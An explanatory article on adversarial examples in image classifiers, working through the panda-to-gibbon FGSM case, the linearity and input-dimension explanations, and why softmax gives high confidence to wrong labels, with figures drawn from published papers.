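# Adversarial examples and the panda-gibbon case: why small input shifts raise classifier confidence in the wrong class

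## What happened when a classifier took a panda for a gibbon?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, though it looks the same to a person. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they changed its pixel values by an amount too small to see, the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

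An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list. The three researchers, all at Google, used GoogLeNet, a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled pictures tunes its several million adjustable constants, called parameters. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and entered it in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some as close as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". It came first, so the panda error came from one of the best designs of its day. The winning entry averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each picture, and the right class was missing from its five best guesses for only 6.67% of the pictures. One network with one crop missed 10.07%.

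### From pixel values to a label

GoogLeNet receives a picture as a list of numbers. The picture is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In an ordinary image file, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Software converts these to real numbers on a smaller scale before the first layer of the network. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, so changing the picture moves the point.

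At the far end, the network's last layer of parameters produces 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. If z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ are the logits, the softmax value of class k is

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits of 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for nematode. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the softmax values come out at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

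The model's prediction is the class with the highest value, and that value is called its confidence. The term is slightly misleading, because the value comes from a formula, and a confidence of 57.7% does not necessarily mean a 57.7% chance that the prediction is right.

The logit gap is the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right class. In the invented example, the gap between gibbon and panda is −1. The two classes tie when the gap reaches zero. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, and an attack succeeds when it moves the picture across one.

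An attacker can find a misleading change to a picture with the same tools that trained the network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, with the pictures held fixed, to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the usual loss for a softmax classifier as the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. This loss is 0.55 at 57.7% confidence in "panda" and would be zero at 100%. The attacker raises it by adjusting the picture while the parameters stay fixed.

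The attacker uses the input gradient to choose how to change the pixels. This gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the 150,528 pixel values, that measure how fast the loss changes as each value changes. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes in a network, computes them all in one backward pass. It requires the network's parameters, so the panda example is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access to the model.

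The perturbation is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the pixel values. Two measures of its size are the max norm and the Euclidean norm. The max norm is the largest single change in the list. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the old point and the new one, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values by 0.007 has a max norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of about 2.7.

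The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared the two norms on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. He found that a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart by the Euclidean norm, while a 4 with random noise added, still a 4, was 4.8 from its clean original. By that measure, a real change of digit is smaller than harmless noise. The max norm orders them sensibly, with 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the change of digit. A cap on the max norm also stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to draw a new stroke.

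### Two discoveries in 2013

Adversarial examples existed before the panda. Spammers had long disguised tell-tale words to get past filters, and researchers had worked out attacks on linear classifiers and a few other simple types. Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to a much wider range of models by following the gradient, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). In one demonstration, they attacked a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed a 3 in small steps, up to a total of 5,000 grey levels across its 784 pixels. The classifier reliably labelled the result a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one.

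In their main test, Biggio and colleagues added keywords to malicious PDF files until a detector classified the files as harmless. Against a linear detector, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough. Neural networks appeared harder to fool, but the researchers attributed this to flat regions where the slope was close to zero, which left the search with no direction to follow. They also advised attackers not to stop just past the decision boundary, because a defender could then catch the files by shifting the threshold slightly.

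*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, posted 21 December 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks misclassify ordinary photographs. The method started from a real picture and used an optimisation procedure called L-BFGS to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class. It worked reliably but was too slow to generate such examples in bulk during training.

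Goodfellow, who helped write Szegedy's paper, describes the work of the two groups as concurrent. Biggio's group published earlier in 2013, but the oldest written record he has of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. He also says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while working on Szegedy's paper. The panda fits the term's original, narrower meaning, but by 2018 he preferred a wider one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a clean picture.

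### A single step of 0.007

What Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added in 2014 was speed. They replaced the long search with one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, giving +1 if it goes up and −1 if it goes down. The number ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step, and η (eta) is the perturbation the attacker adds to x.

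If the first three slopes were 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05, then with ε = 0.007 the first three changes would be +0.007, −0.007 and +0.007. The changes are the same size, even though the slopes differ, because the max norm lets each value move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. If the loss behaves roughly like a straight line over so short a distance, it rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

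For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007 and applied the formula once. The classifier's confidence in "gibbon" was then 99.3%, which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss rose from 0.55 to at least about 5. This rise is the sum of the effects of each pixel's shift, which are tiny individually.

FGSM does not search for the smallest perturbation that would work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method in general as designed to be fast rather than optimal. A smaller change might well have been enough to make the classifier mislabel the panda.

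### How to read the figure

The published figure is laid out like a sum. The left image is the panda, which the classifier identified with 57.7% confidence. Next come a plus sign, the factor 0.007 and a square of coloured speckle. The right image looks like the same panda but is labelled "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. Most misunderstandings of the case come from reading this sum too quickly.

The two famous percentages, 57.7% and 99.3%, measure confidence in different classes. Confidence in "panda" fell from 57.7% to 0.7% or less, while confidence in "gibbon" rose to 99.3%. The figure does not give the starting value for "gibbon", but it cannot have been above 42.3%.

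The panda image came from an untargeted attack. The formula contains only the correct label, so the step pushes the picture away from "panda" without specifying which class replaces it. The classifier, GoogLeNet, determined that the new label would be "gibbon". A targeted attack needs a different formula, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the panda, sets beside the original. The attacker replaces the correct label y with the desired wrong class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for t goes down. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who has to be mistaken for a person with access. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted steps can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

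The classifier labeled the speckled pattern in the figure's middle panel "nematode" (a kind of worm), with 8.2% confidence. Since that was the top class, "gibbon" scored no more than 8.2% on the pattern alone, so the pattern is not a faint picture of a gibbon laid over the panda. It produces the label "gibbon" only in combination with this photograph. The panel also shows the pattern about 143 times stronger than it was in the experiment, because it displays the signs themselves, +1 and −1, before the multiplication by 0.007. At its true strength, the pattern would look like a blank, uniform square.

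The panda is a single example, so it cannot show how often the method succeeds. The 2014 paper reports success rates for smaller problems and larger steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, which is a deeper model, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network of the same family with ε = 0.1 got 87.15% wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A step of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, which is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily.

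Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues measured the fast method's success rate on ImageNet by running it on all 50,000 validation pictures against Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. Even their smallest step, an invisible change of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, cut the share of correct first guesses by about half. Many pictures still kept their correct label, so a reader who takes the panda as typical will expect too much of a single step.

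### Would a saved copy still be a gibbon?

Goodfellow's two published descriptions of the size of the change differ. An 8-bit file cannot record differences finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to bright, and Goodfellow and colleagues based part of their argument on this limit, reasoning that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences that the camera or the file would discard. In the caption of the panda figure, they wrote that 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article for general readers, Goodfellow wrote that the change applied to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit version used for publication.

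Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other. A change of one whole step alters an 8-bit file, because a value of 117 becomes 118 or 116. If the software rounds to the nearest whole number, only a change of less than half a step leaves the file unchanged.

The number of 8-bit steps in 0.007 depends on the pixel scale. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) mentions two common scales. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.0039, so 0.007 is nearly two steps. On a scale from −1 to 1, one step is about 0.0078, so 0.007 is about nine-tenths of a step, which fits the caption better. Rounding would then make the perturbation slightly larger. The file would change on either scale, so the later remark is either loosely worded or assumes some other conversion.

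The two readings predict different results for anyone who saves the picture and loads it again. Bonnet and colleagues found that rounding completely cancels an FGSM perturbation smaller than half a step, but enlarges one between half a step and a whole step. In the first case, the saved "gibbon" would be identical to the original photograph, and GoogLeNet would label it "panda" at 57.7% as before. In the second case, the attack has a good chance of surviving. The 99.3% was measured on the numbers that went into the network, and it carries over to a file only in the second case. The same doubt applies to much of the later literature. Of 25 papers on adversarial examples from two computer-vision conferences in 2019, 88% proposed attacks whose output was not a valid image file, and Bonnet and colleagues note that the pictures printed in such papers may no longer fool a classifier.

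The problem is worst when an attacker has to hand over a file. *DMS* (2024) describes how saving an adversarial image alters almost every pixel value and weakens the attack, especially when the attacker prepares the image on one model and sends it to another. A somewhat larger step avoids this. Kurakin and colleagues worked in whole numbers from 0 to 255 throughout, so rounding did not change their perturbations. They then printed some of the altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, and the classifier still misclassified a large fraction of them.

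## How can changes too small to see move a score so far?

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda error by the way 150,528 tiny shifts in pixel values add up. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which computes its score as a weighted sum of the inputs:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the picture, a list of n pixel values, and w is a list of n weights, one for each value. When the attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes

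w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The perturbation therefore moves the score by w·η, and by the same amount for every picture.

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible, but no entry of η may exceed ε in size. Each entry contributes its own product, wᵢηᵢ, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. If a weight is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The contribution is ε|wᵢ| in both cases. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and the gain is

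ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the three contributions are 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, which add up to 0.008. Lecture notes from MIT write the same gain as ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the weights' sizes.

The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the gain in the score is proportional to the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that in a large enough picture, many minute changes can add up to one large change in the output. They compared this to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear score depends only on the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the picture is much stronger.

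For the panda, n·ε is 150,528 × 0.007, or about 1,054. An average slope of 0.0107 per input would therefore raise the logit gap between "gibbon" and "panda" by about 11.3. The slope is assumed for illustration because the 2014 paper does not give GoogLeNet's slopes. That rise would be enough to turn 57.7% for "panda" and, say, 0.1% for "gibbon" into 0.7% and 99.3%, although each pixel value would contribute only about 0.000075 to it. The calculation also assumes that every change pushes the gap in the same direction. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel.

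### An exact case: telling 3s from 7s

FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation exactly for logistic regression, a simple classifier that chooses between two classes by computing w·x + b, where b is a constant, and converting the result to a probability. Let s be this score, with its sign set so that a positive s favours the correct class. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), which rises as s falls, so the perturbation that lowers s the most also raises the loss the most. The slopes of the loss are the weights multiplied by one common factor, so the signs that FGSM uses are the signs of the weights, or all of their opposites. After the attack the loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s)), the highest that any perturbation with the same max norm can produce.

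Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong, and 99% wrong after a sign step with ε = 0.25. The weights are the same for every picture, so the whole test needed only one pattern of signs, which was reversed for the 7s. Although the step was large, n·ε was only 784 × 0.25 = 196, less than a fifth of the panda's figure.

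In a deep network, FGSM is an approximation for two reasons. First, it uses slopes calculated at the original picture, which can change as the pixels change, so the predicted gain is right only if the slopes stay roughly the same over the whole step. Second, with more than two classes, the pattern that raises the loss fastest may not be the one that most favours a particular wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once.

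### Why the same step works on deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. They pointed to the units engineers use to build these networks. A ReLU, the most popular kind, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. An LSTM, a network for sequences such as text, has a memory that changes largely by addition.

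Designers chose nearly linear units because they are easier to train. The older sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, where the slope is almost zero and training stalls. Practitioners therefore tune sigmoid networks to spend most of their time on the steep, nearly straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried units with a quadratic response, but every such model that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data.

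A ReLU network is piecewise linear, according to the MIT notes. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, the logit gap is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the derivation for w·x applies to it exactly. A step that switches some ReLUs moves the picture into a neighbouring linear piece with different slopes. How well FGSM works depends on how much the slopes change along the way.

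In his article for general readers, Goodfellow illustrated this with a picture of a car. He computed an adversarial perturbation, added it to the picture at strengths from −10 to +10 times its original size, and plotted the network's logits at each strength. Far from the clean picture, the logits followed straight lines, so the predictions became extreme. The 2014 paper has a similar plot for a handwritten 4 and a maxout network, in which the ten logits run in visibly straight segments. The network labels the image "4" only in a narrow range around the clean image and mislabels it over a wide range of step sizes.

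Each plot follows one picture along one line, and the car's logits are straight at distances where the picture no longer looks natural. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give better evidence for short steps. If a network is close to linear around a picture, a max-norm attack should raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. They trained many networks of one design on CIFAR-10, using several defences at different strengths, then attacked them with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, about the size of the change to the panda picture. The attack took several steps and recomputed the slopes each time, so it could exploit any curvature.

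The share of pictures whose class the attack could change rose with the average size of the slopes, along nearly the same curve whichever defence the network had. Penalising large slopes during training also protected the networks about as well as training them on the multi-step attack. So for steps this small, the slopes at the original picture account for much of the attack's effect.

Networks with random weights are vulnerable to the same step. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient, shorter than the input by a factor of about √n, is enough to flip the sign of such a network's output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers and other kinds of unit. These theorems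 do not cover a trained GoogLeNet, but they show that training is not necessary for a single step to work.

### Does the gain really grow with n?

The gain ε·m·n is proportional to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that m shrinks as n grows. Before training, software sets the weights to random values. Many of the n random terms in a unit's weighted sum cancel, so the sum typically grows like m·√n. To keep the sum at a steady size, the software makes m proportional to 1/√n. The attacker's terms do not cancel, so the gain is proportional to ε·n·(1/√n) = ε·√n.

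The correction is large for real pictures. The panda picture has 192 times as many inputs as an MNIST digit. With fixed weights, the same ε would move the score 192 times as far, but with weights that shrink like 1/√n it would move the score only about 14 times as far. With weights of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, the panda step would move a single linear score by about 2.7. The slope of 0.0107 assumed earlier is about four times as large. Training could make up the difference, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that slopes on test pictures rose during training and that the last few points of accuracy required much larger slopes.

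Their theorems apply to networks at the start of training. To see what happened after training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. The summed slopes and the vulnerability still grew like √n, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, weakened this relation and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

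Part of this result may come from batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of training pictures. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the link between the number of inputs and vulnerability disappeared. Batch normalisation also made networks easier to attack at a fixed picture size. With it, VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, had the right class among its top five guesses for 91.5% of clean pictures, up from 90.4%, but for only 22.0% of attacked pictures, down from 32.8%. Batch normalisation cannot explain the panda result, because it was introduced in 2015, after that experiment.

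### Larger pictures and a linear classifier that resists

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The perturbation's effect w·η grows with the number of inputs, but so does the original score w·x. If both grow at the same rate, a larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether extra pixels make an attack less visible. They trained one linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s in the original 28 × 28 pictures, and another to do so in pictures enlarged to 200 × 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. They added a little random noise to both sets, and both classifiers got 2.7% of the clean digits wrong. To make 99% of the digits wrong, the perturbation needed a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. This is a typical change of about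 0.16 per pixel in each case, so the extra pixels did not make the attack less visible.

This result is compatible with growth like √n. The attacker's contributions to the score always add up, so w·η grows like m·n. If the picture's own contributions partly cancel, as they do when the weights are random, w·x grows only like m·√n, and the ratio of w·η to w·x grows like √n. But when the weights form a template of the digit, the picture's contributions mostly add up too, and the ratio stays constant.

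Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In their 100 × 100 pixel images, the left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine learned to separate the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. A person would also place the result halfway between the classes. The problem is artificial, but it refutes the claim that every linear classifier with enough inputs has adversarial examples.

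Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the 3-versus-7 experiment had much to do with the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that a person would not readily connect the pattern of the weights' signs with the difference between a 3 and a 7, but Tanay and Griffin found that the weights themselves looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. The attack on the digits therefore makes broad, visible changes related to their shapes, while the panda's perturbation is fine speckle with no evident meaning. The experiment confirms that many small changes can add up to a large change in the score, but it is weak evidence that both errors have the same cause.

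Neural networks, unlike Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, tend to become more vulnerable when pictures are enlarged. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues made "big MNIST" by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, however, doubling the picture's side also doubled the Euclidean norm an attack needed, so the change per pixel stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable robustness follows this rule, and attributed the ordinary networks' extra vulnerability to weak training.

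To ensure that larger pictures contained more information and not just copied pixels, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on photographs of food and of vegetable seeds and on pictures from ten AI image generators. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and the largest size, this figure for the most robust network fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on the generated pictures.

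Those figures are squared, so the typical change per pixel value shrank by a factor of roughly 2.4 on food and nearly 5 on the generated pictures. The number of inputs rose 39-fold, and growth like √n would predict a factor of about 6. Some undefended networks exceeded that. For example, the change needed to fool a ResNet-50, a standard image network, shrank by a factor of about 11 on the generated pictures. Vulnerability rose with resolution on all three sets of pictures, but the rate varied. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design of the networks or the way real pictures are spread through a space of so many dimensions.

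### What is left of the linear account

The derivation still explains how the panda attack could work. Small changes add up when their signs match the slopes, and the tests by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support treating a deep network as nearly linear over so short a step. But the black-and-white pictures contradict the broader claim that linearity and a large number of inputs are enough to cause adversarial examples.

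A better criterion is whether the attack's gain exceeds the correct class's lead. For a linear classifier, that gain is ε‖w‖₁. In the black-and-white problem, success requires a step of 0.5, half the range from black to white. For the 3s and 7s, a step of 0.25 was enough for nearly every digit, and for GoogLeNet's panda, 0.007 was enough. The number of inputs affects both the gain and the lead, so it does not determine by itself whether an attack succeeds. The panda was vulnerable because GoogLeNet's slopes, added up over all the pixels, were large compared with its lead for "panda". The linear account does not explain why training left them so large relative to the lead. Tanay and Griffin's answer is that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data while still separating the classes well.

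## Why is the wrong answer confident and not a near tie?

An attack that only just crosses a decision boundary produces a near tie, because the two classes have equal scores on the boundary. The panda attack reached 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" because its step went well past the boundary. The logit gap between "gibbon" and "panda" kept growing roughly in proportion to the length of the step, and softmax turns a gap of a few units into odds that strongly favor one class.

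The odds follow from the softmax formula. Dividing gibbon's value by panda's cancels the sum that both have in the denominator, which leaves

p(gibbon) / p(panda) = exp(logit gap)

A gap of 0 gives odds of 1 to 1. Each unit of gap multiplies the odds by 2.718, so a gap of 2.3 gives odds of about 10 to 1 and a gap of 4.6 gives about 100 to 1. Going from an even split to 99% therefore takes a gap of less than five, and the panda step moved the gap by about 11.

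### The path from panda to gibbon

Goodfellow and colleagues published only the two ends of the path, so the values in between depend on assumptions. If "gibbon" started at 0.1% and "panda" at 57.7%, the gap started at ln(0.1/57.7), or −6.36. With the average slope of 0.0107 assumed earlier, the full step raises the gap by 11.27, to 4.91. If the logits change linearly, the gap rises at a constant rate. Ignoring the other 998 classes, the probability of "gibbon" is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)).

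| Part of the step | Change per pixel value | Logit gap | Gibbon's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −6.36 | 0.2% |
| One quarter | 0.0018 | −3.54 | 2.8% |
| Half | 0.0035 | −0.72 | 33% |
| 56% | 0.0040 | 0 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0.0053 | 2.09 | 89% |
| Full step | 0.0070 | 4.91 | 99.3% |

As the step gets longer, the gap between the wrong class's score and the right class's score grows at a constant rate, but the wrong class's share of the probability hardly moves at first, then rises quickly, then flattens out near 100%. The share is between 25% and 75% for only about a fifth of the step, so an attacker who picks a step length without knowing where the boundary is will usually miss the part that gives a near tie.

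The crossing point depends on the assumption that "gibbon" started at 0.1%. If it had started at 42.3%, the highest value the published figures allow, the picture would have crossed the boundary after about 6% of the step. If it had started at 0.001%, the picture would have crossed after about 69%, which still leaves nearly a third of the step beyond the boundary.

The other classes matter more in the middle of the path than at its end. Under the same assumption, their combined confidence was 42.2% before the attack, so the actual confidence in "gibbon" may have been well under 50% when it overtook "panda", and a third class may have ranked first for part of the path. By the end, "panda" and all the other classes together had only 0.7%.

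### Average confidence over whole test sets

When Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on digits and small photographs, average confidence in the wrong labels was also high, at 79.3% for the simple softmax classifier and about 97% for the two maxout networks.

The softmax classifier made the most errors but was the least confident in them. An attack's success rate depends on how many pictures cross a boundary, while confidence depends on how far the wrong class's score then moves ahead of the others, which can happen faster in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues also used large steps and applied the same step size to every picture in a set, so a digit that would have changed class at 0.1 was still shifted by the full 0.25.

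A stronger attack raises confidence even further. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) attacked ordinary networks on four image datasets, using 80 small steps that changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 in total on MNIST and 0.1 on the others. Average confidence on the attacked images was between 99.9% and 100% on all four datasets. By comparison, the network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, averaged only 75.1% confidence on clean test images and misclassified about a third of them.

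### What happens after 100%

Confidence stops being informative soon after the input crosses the decision boundary. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) followed 1,000 adversarial examples through 100 steps of two attacks on ResNet-50. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small steps along the sign of the gradient, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that also gives the target class a chosen lead. Average confidence jumped to 100% after a couple of steps, while the highest logit kept rising.

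The 100% comes from rounding, since softmax never quite reaches 1. With the 32-bit numbers networks commonly use, a computer returns exactly 1 once the leading logit is about 17 ahead of the rest. If the panda image's logits kept changing linearly, doubling the step to 0.014 would widen the gap to 16.2, just short of that point, and raise gibbon's probability to more than 99.999%.

In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) made three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. ResNet-50 labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Images with the same reported confidence can therefore differ fortyfold in their highest logit. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. The researchers did not limit how visible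 the changes were, so the experiment does not show that an invisible perturbation can produce logits this high.

They also kept the confidence low while making the attack stronger. Their second method raised the logits of two wrong classes together, pushing the lower one harder. Both logits rose far above all the others but stayed close to each other, so the confidence remained at about 0.6. Judging the attack by its confidence would therefore have understated its strength.

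A network can be confident in the wrong class without giving it a high logit. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found that the highest logit of a small MNIST network averaged 16.5 on clean digits, 10.8 on digits altered by BIM and 8.8 on those altered by FGSM. They suggest that it may be easier for an attack to lower the other classes' logits than to raise that of the wrong class. Softmax gives the same result either way, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

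### No answer for "none of these"

In the earlier example, logits of 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for nematode gave "panda" 66.5%. Subtracting 10 from each makes all three strongly negative, but "panda" still gets 66.5%. The softmax values must add up to one, so a classifier with no class for unfamiliar pictures has to divide the whole amount among the classes it has. When an attack lowers the value for "panda", the values for the other classes must rise by the same total amount.

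A sigmoid output avoids this by converting each logit to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. A logit of −8 becomes 0.03% whatever the other logits are, so every class can be improbable at once. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained two otherwise identical networks on MNIST, one with softmax and one with a sigmoid for each class, and attacked both with FGSM at increasing strengths. The sigmoid network was less confident on the attacked digits, but not reliably more accurate. The softmax network lost accuracy faster for steps below about 0.1, but the sigmoid network was less accurate for larger steps.

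Li and colleagues explain the curves by two phases. In the first, the attack mainly lowers the probability of the right class, until the label changes. In the second, it raises the probability of the wrong class. On the worked path, the leading class's probability likewise falls from 99.8% to 50% and then climbs to 99.3%. Different digits reach the boundary at different step sizes, so average confidence over many digits dips much less. In one set of networks, Li and colleagues saw a small upturn in average confidence at a step of about 0.14, which they took as the point where most digits passed into the second phase.

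Those networks came from an experiment on weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Li and colleagues trained the same four-layer design with several strengths of the penalty. On attacked digits, the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so a stronger penalty did not clearly prevent errors. The confidence curves stayed well apart, and the networks with smaller weights were less confident.

The scale of the logits probably explains this. Halving every logit changes no labels or boundaries, but it halves the gaps between logits. A penalty on weights tends to have a similar effect, though it does not shrink all the logits by exactly the same factor. The experiment separates the causes of the error from the causes of the confidence, but it used only one small architecture, one dataset and one weak attack.

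### Does poor calibration explain it?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how well calibrated networks of that time were. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. The average gap was typically between 4% and 10%. It was 5.48% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, whose confidence was too high.

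Guo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training loss, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident about pictures it already classifies correctly. Once a large network gets nearly all its training pictures right, it can reduce the loss further only by widening the gaps between class scores. On CIFAR-100, this late phase of training lowered the test error from 29% to 27% but made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Deeper and wider networks, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay were all associated with poorer calibration, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation.

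Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number T, chosen on held-out pictures. This cut the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted label. With T = 2, it would halve the final gap in the worked path to about 2.46 and lower gibbon's share of the pair from 99.3% to 92%. Gibbon would still overtake panda at 56% of the step. An attacker could restore the 99.3% share by raising ε from 0.007 to about 0.010.

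Newer measurements also count against poor calibration as the main cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined later families of models and, according to the summary in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), found better calibration in designs such as the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues tested even newer networks and found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the opposite of the error Guo found. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly, with a calibration error of 9.4%.

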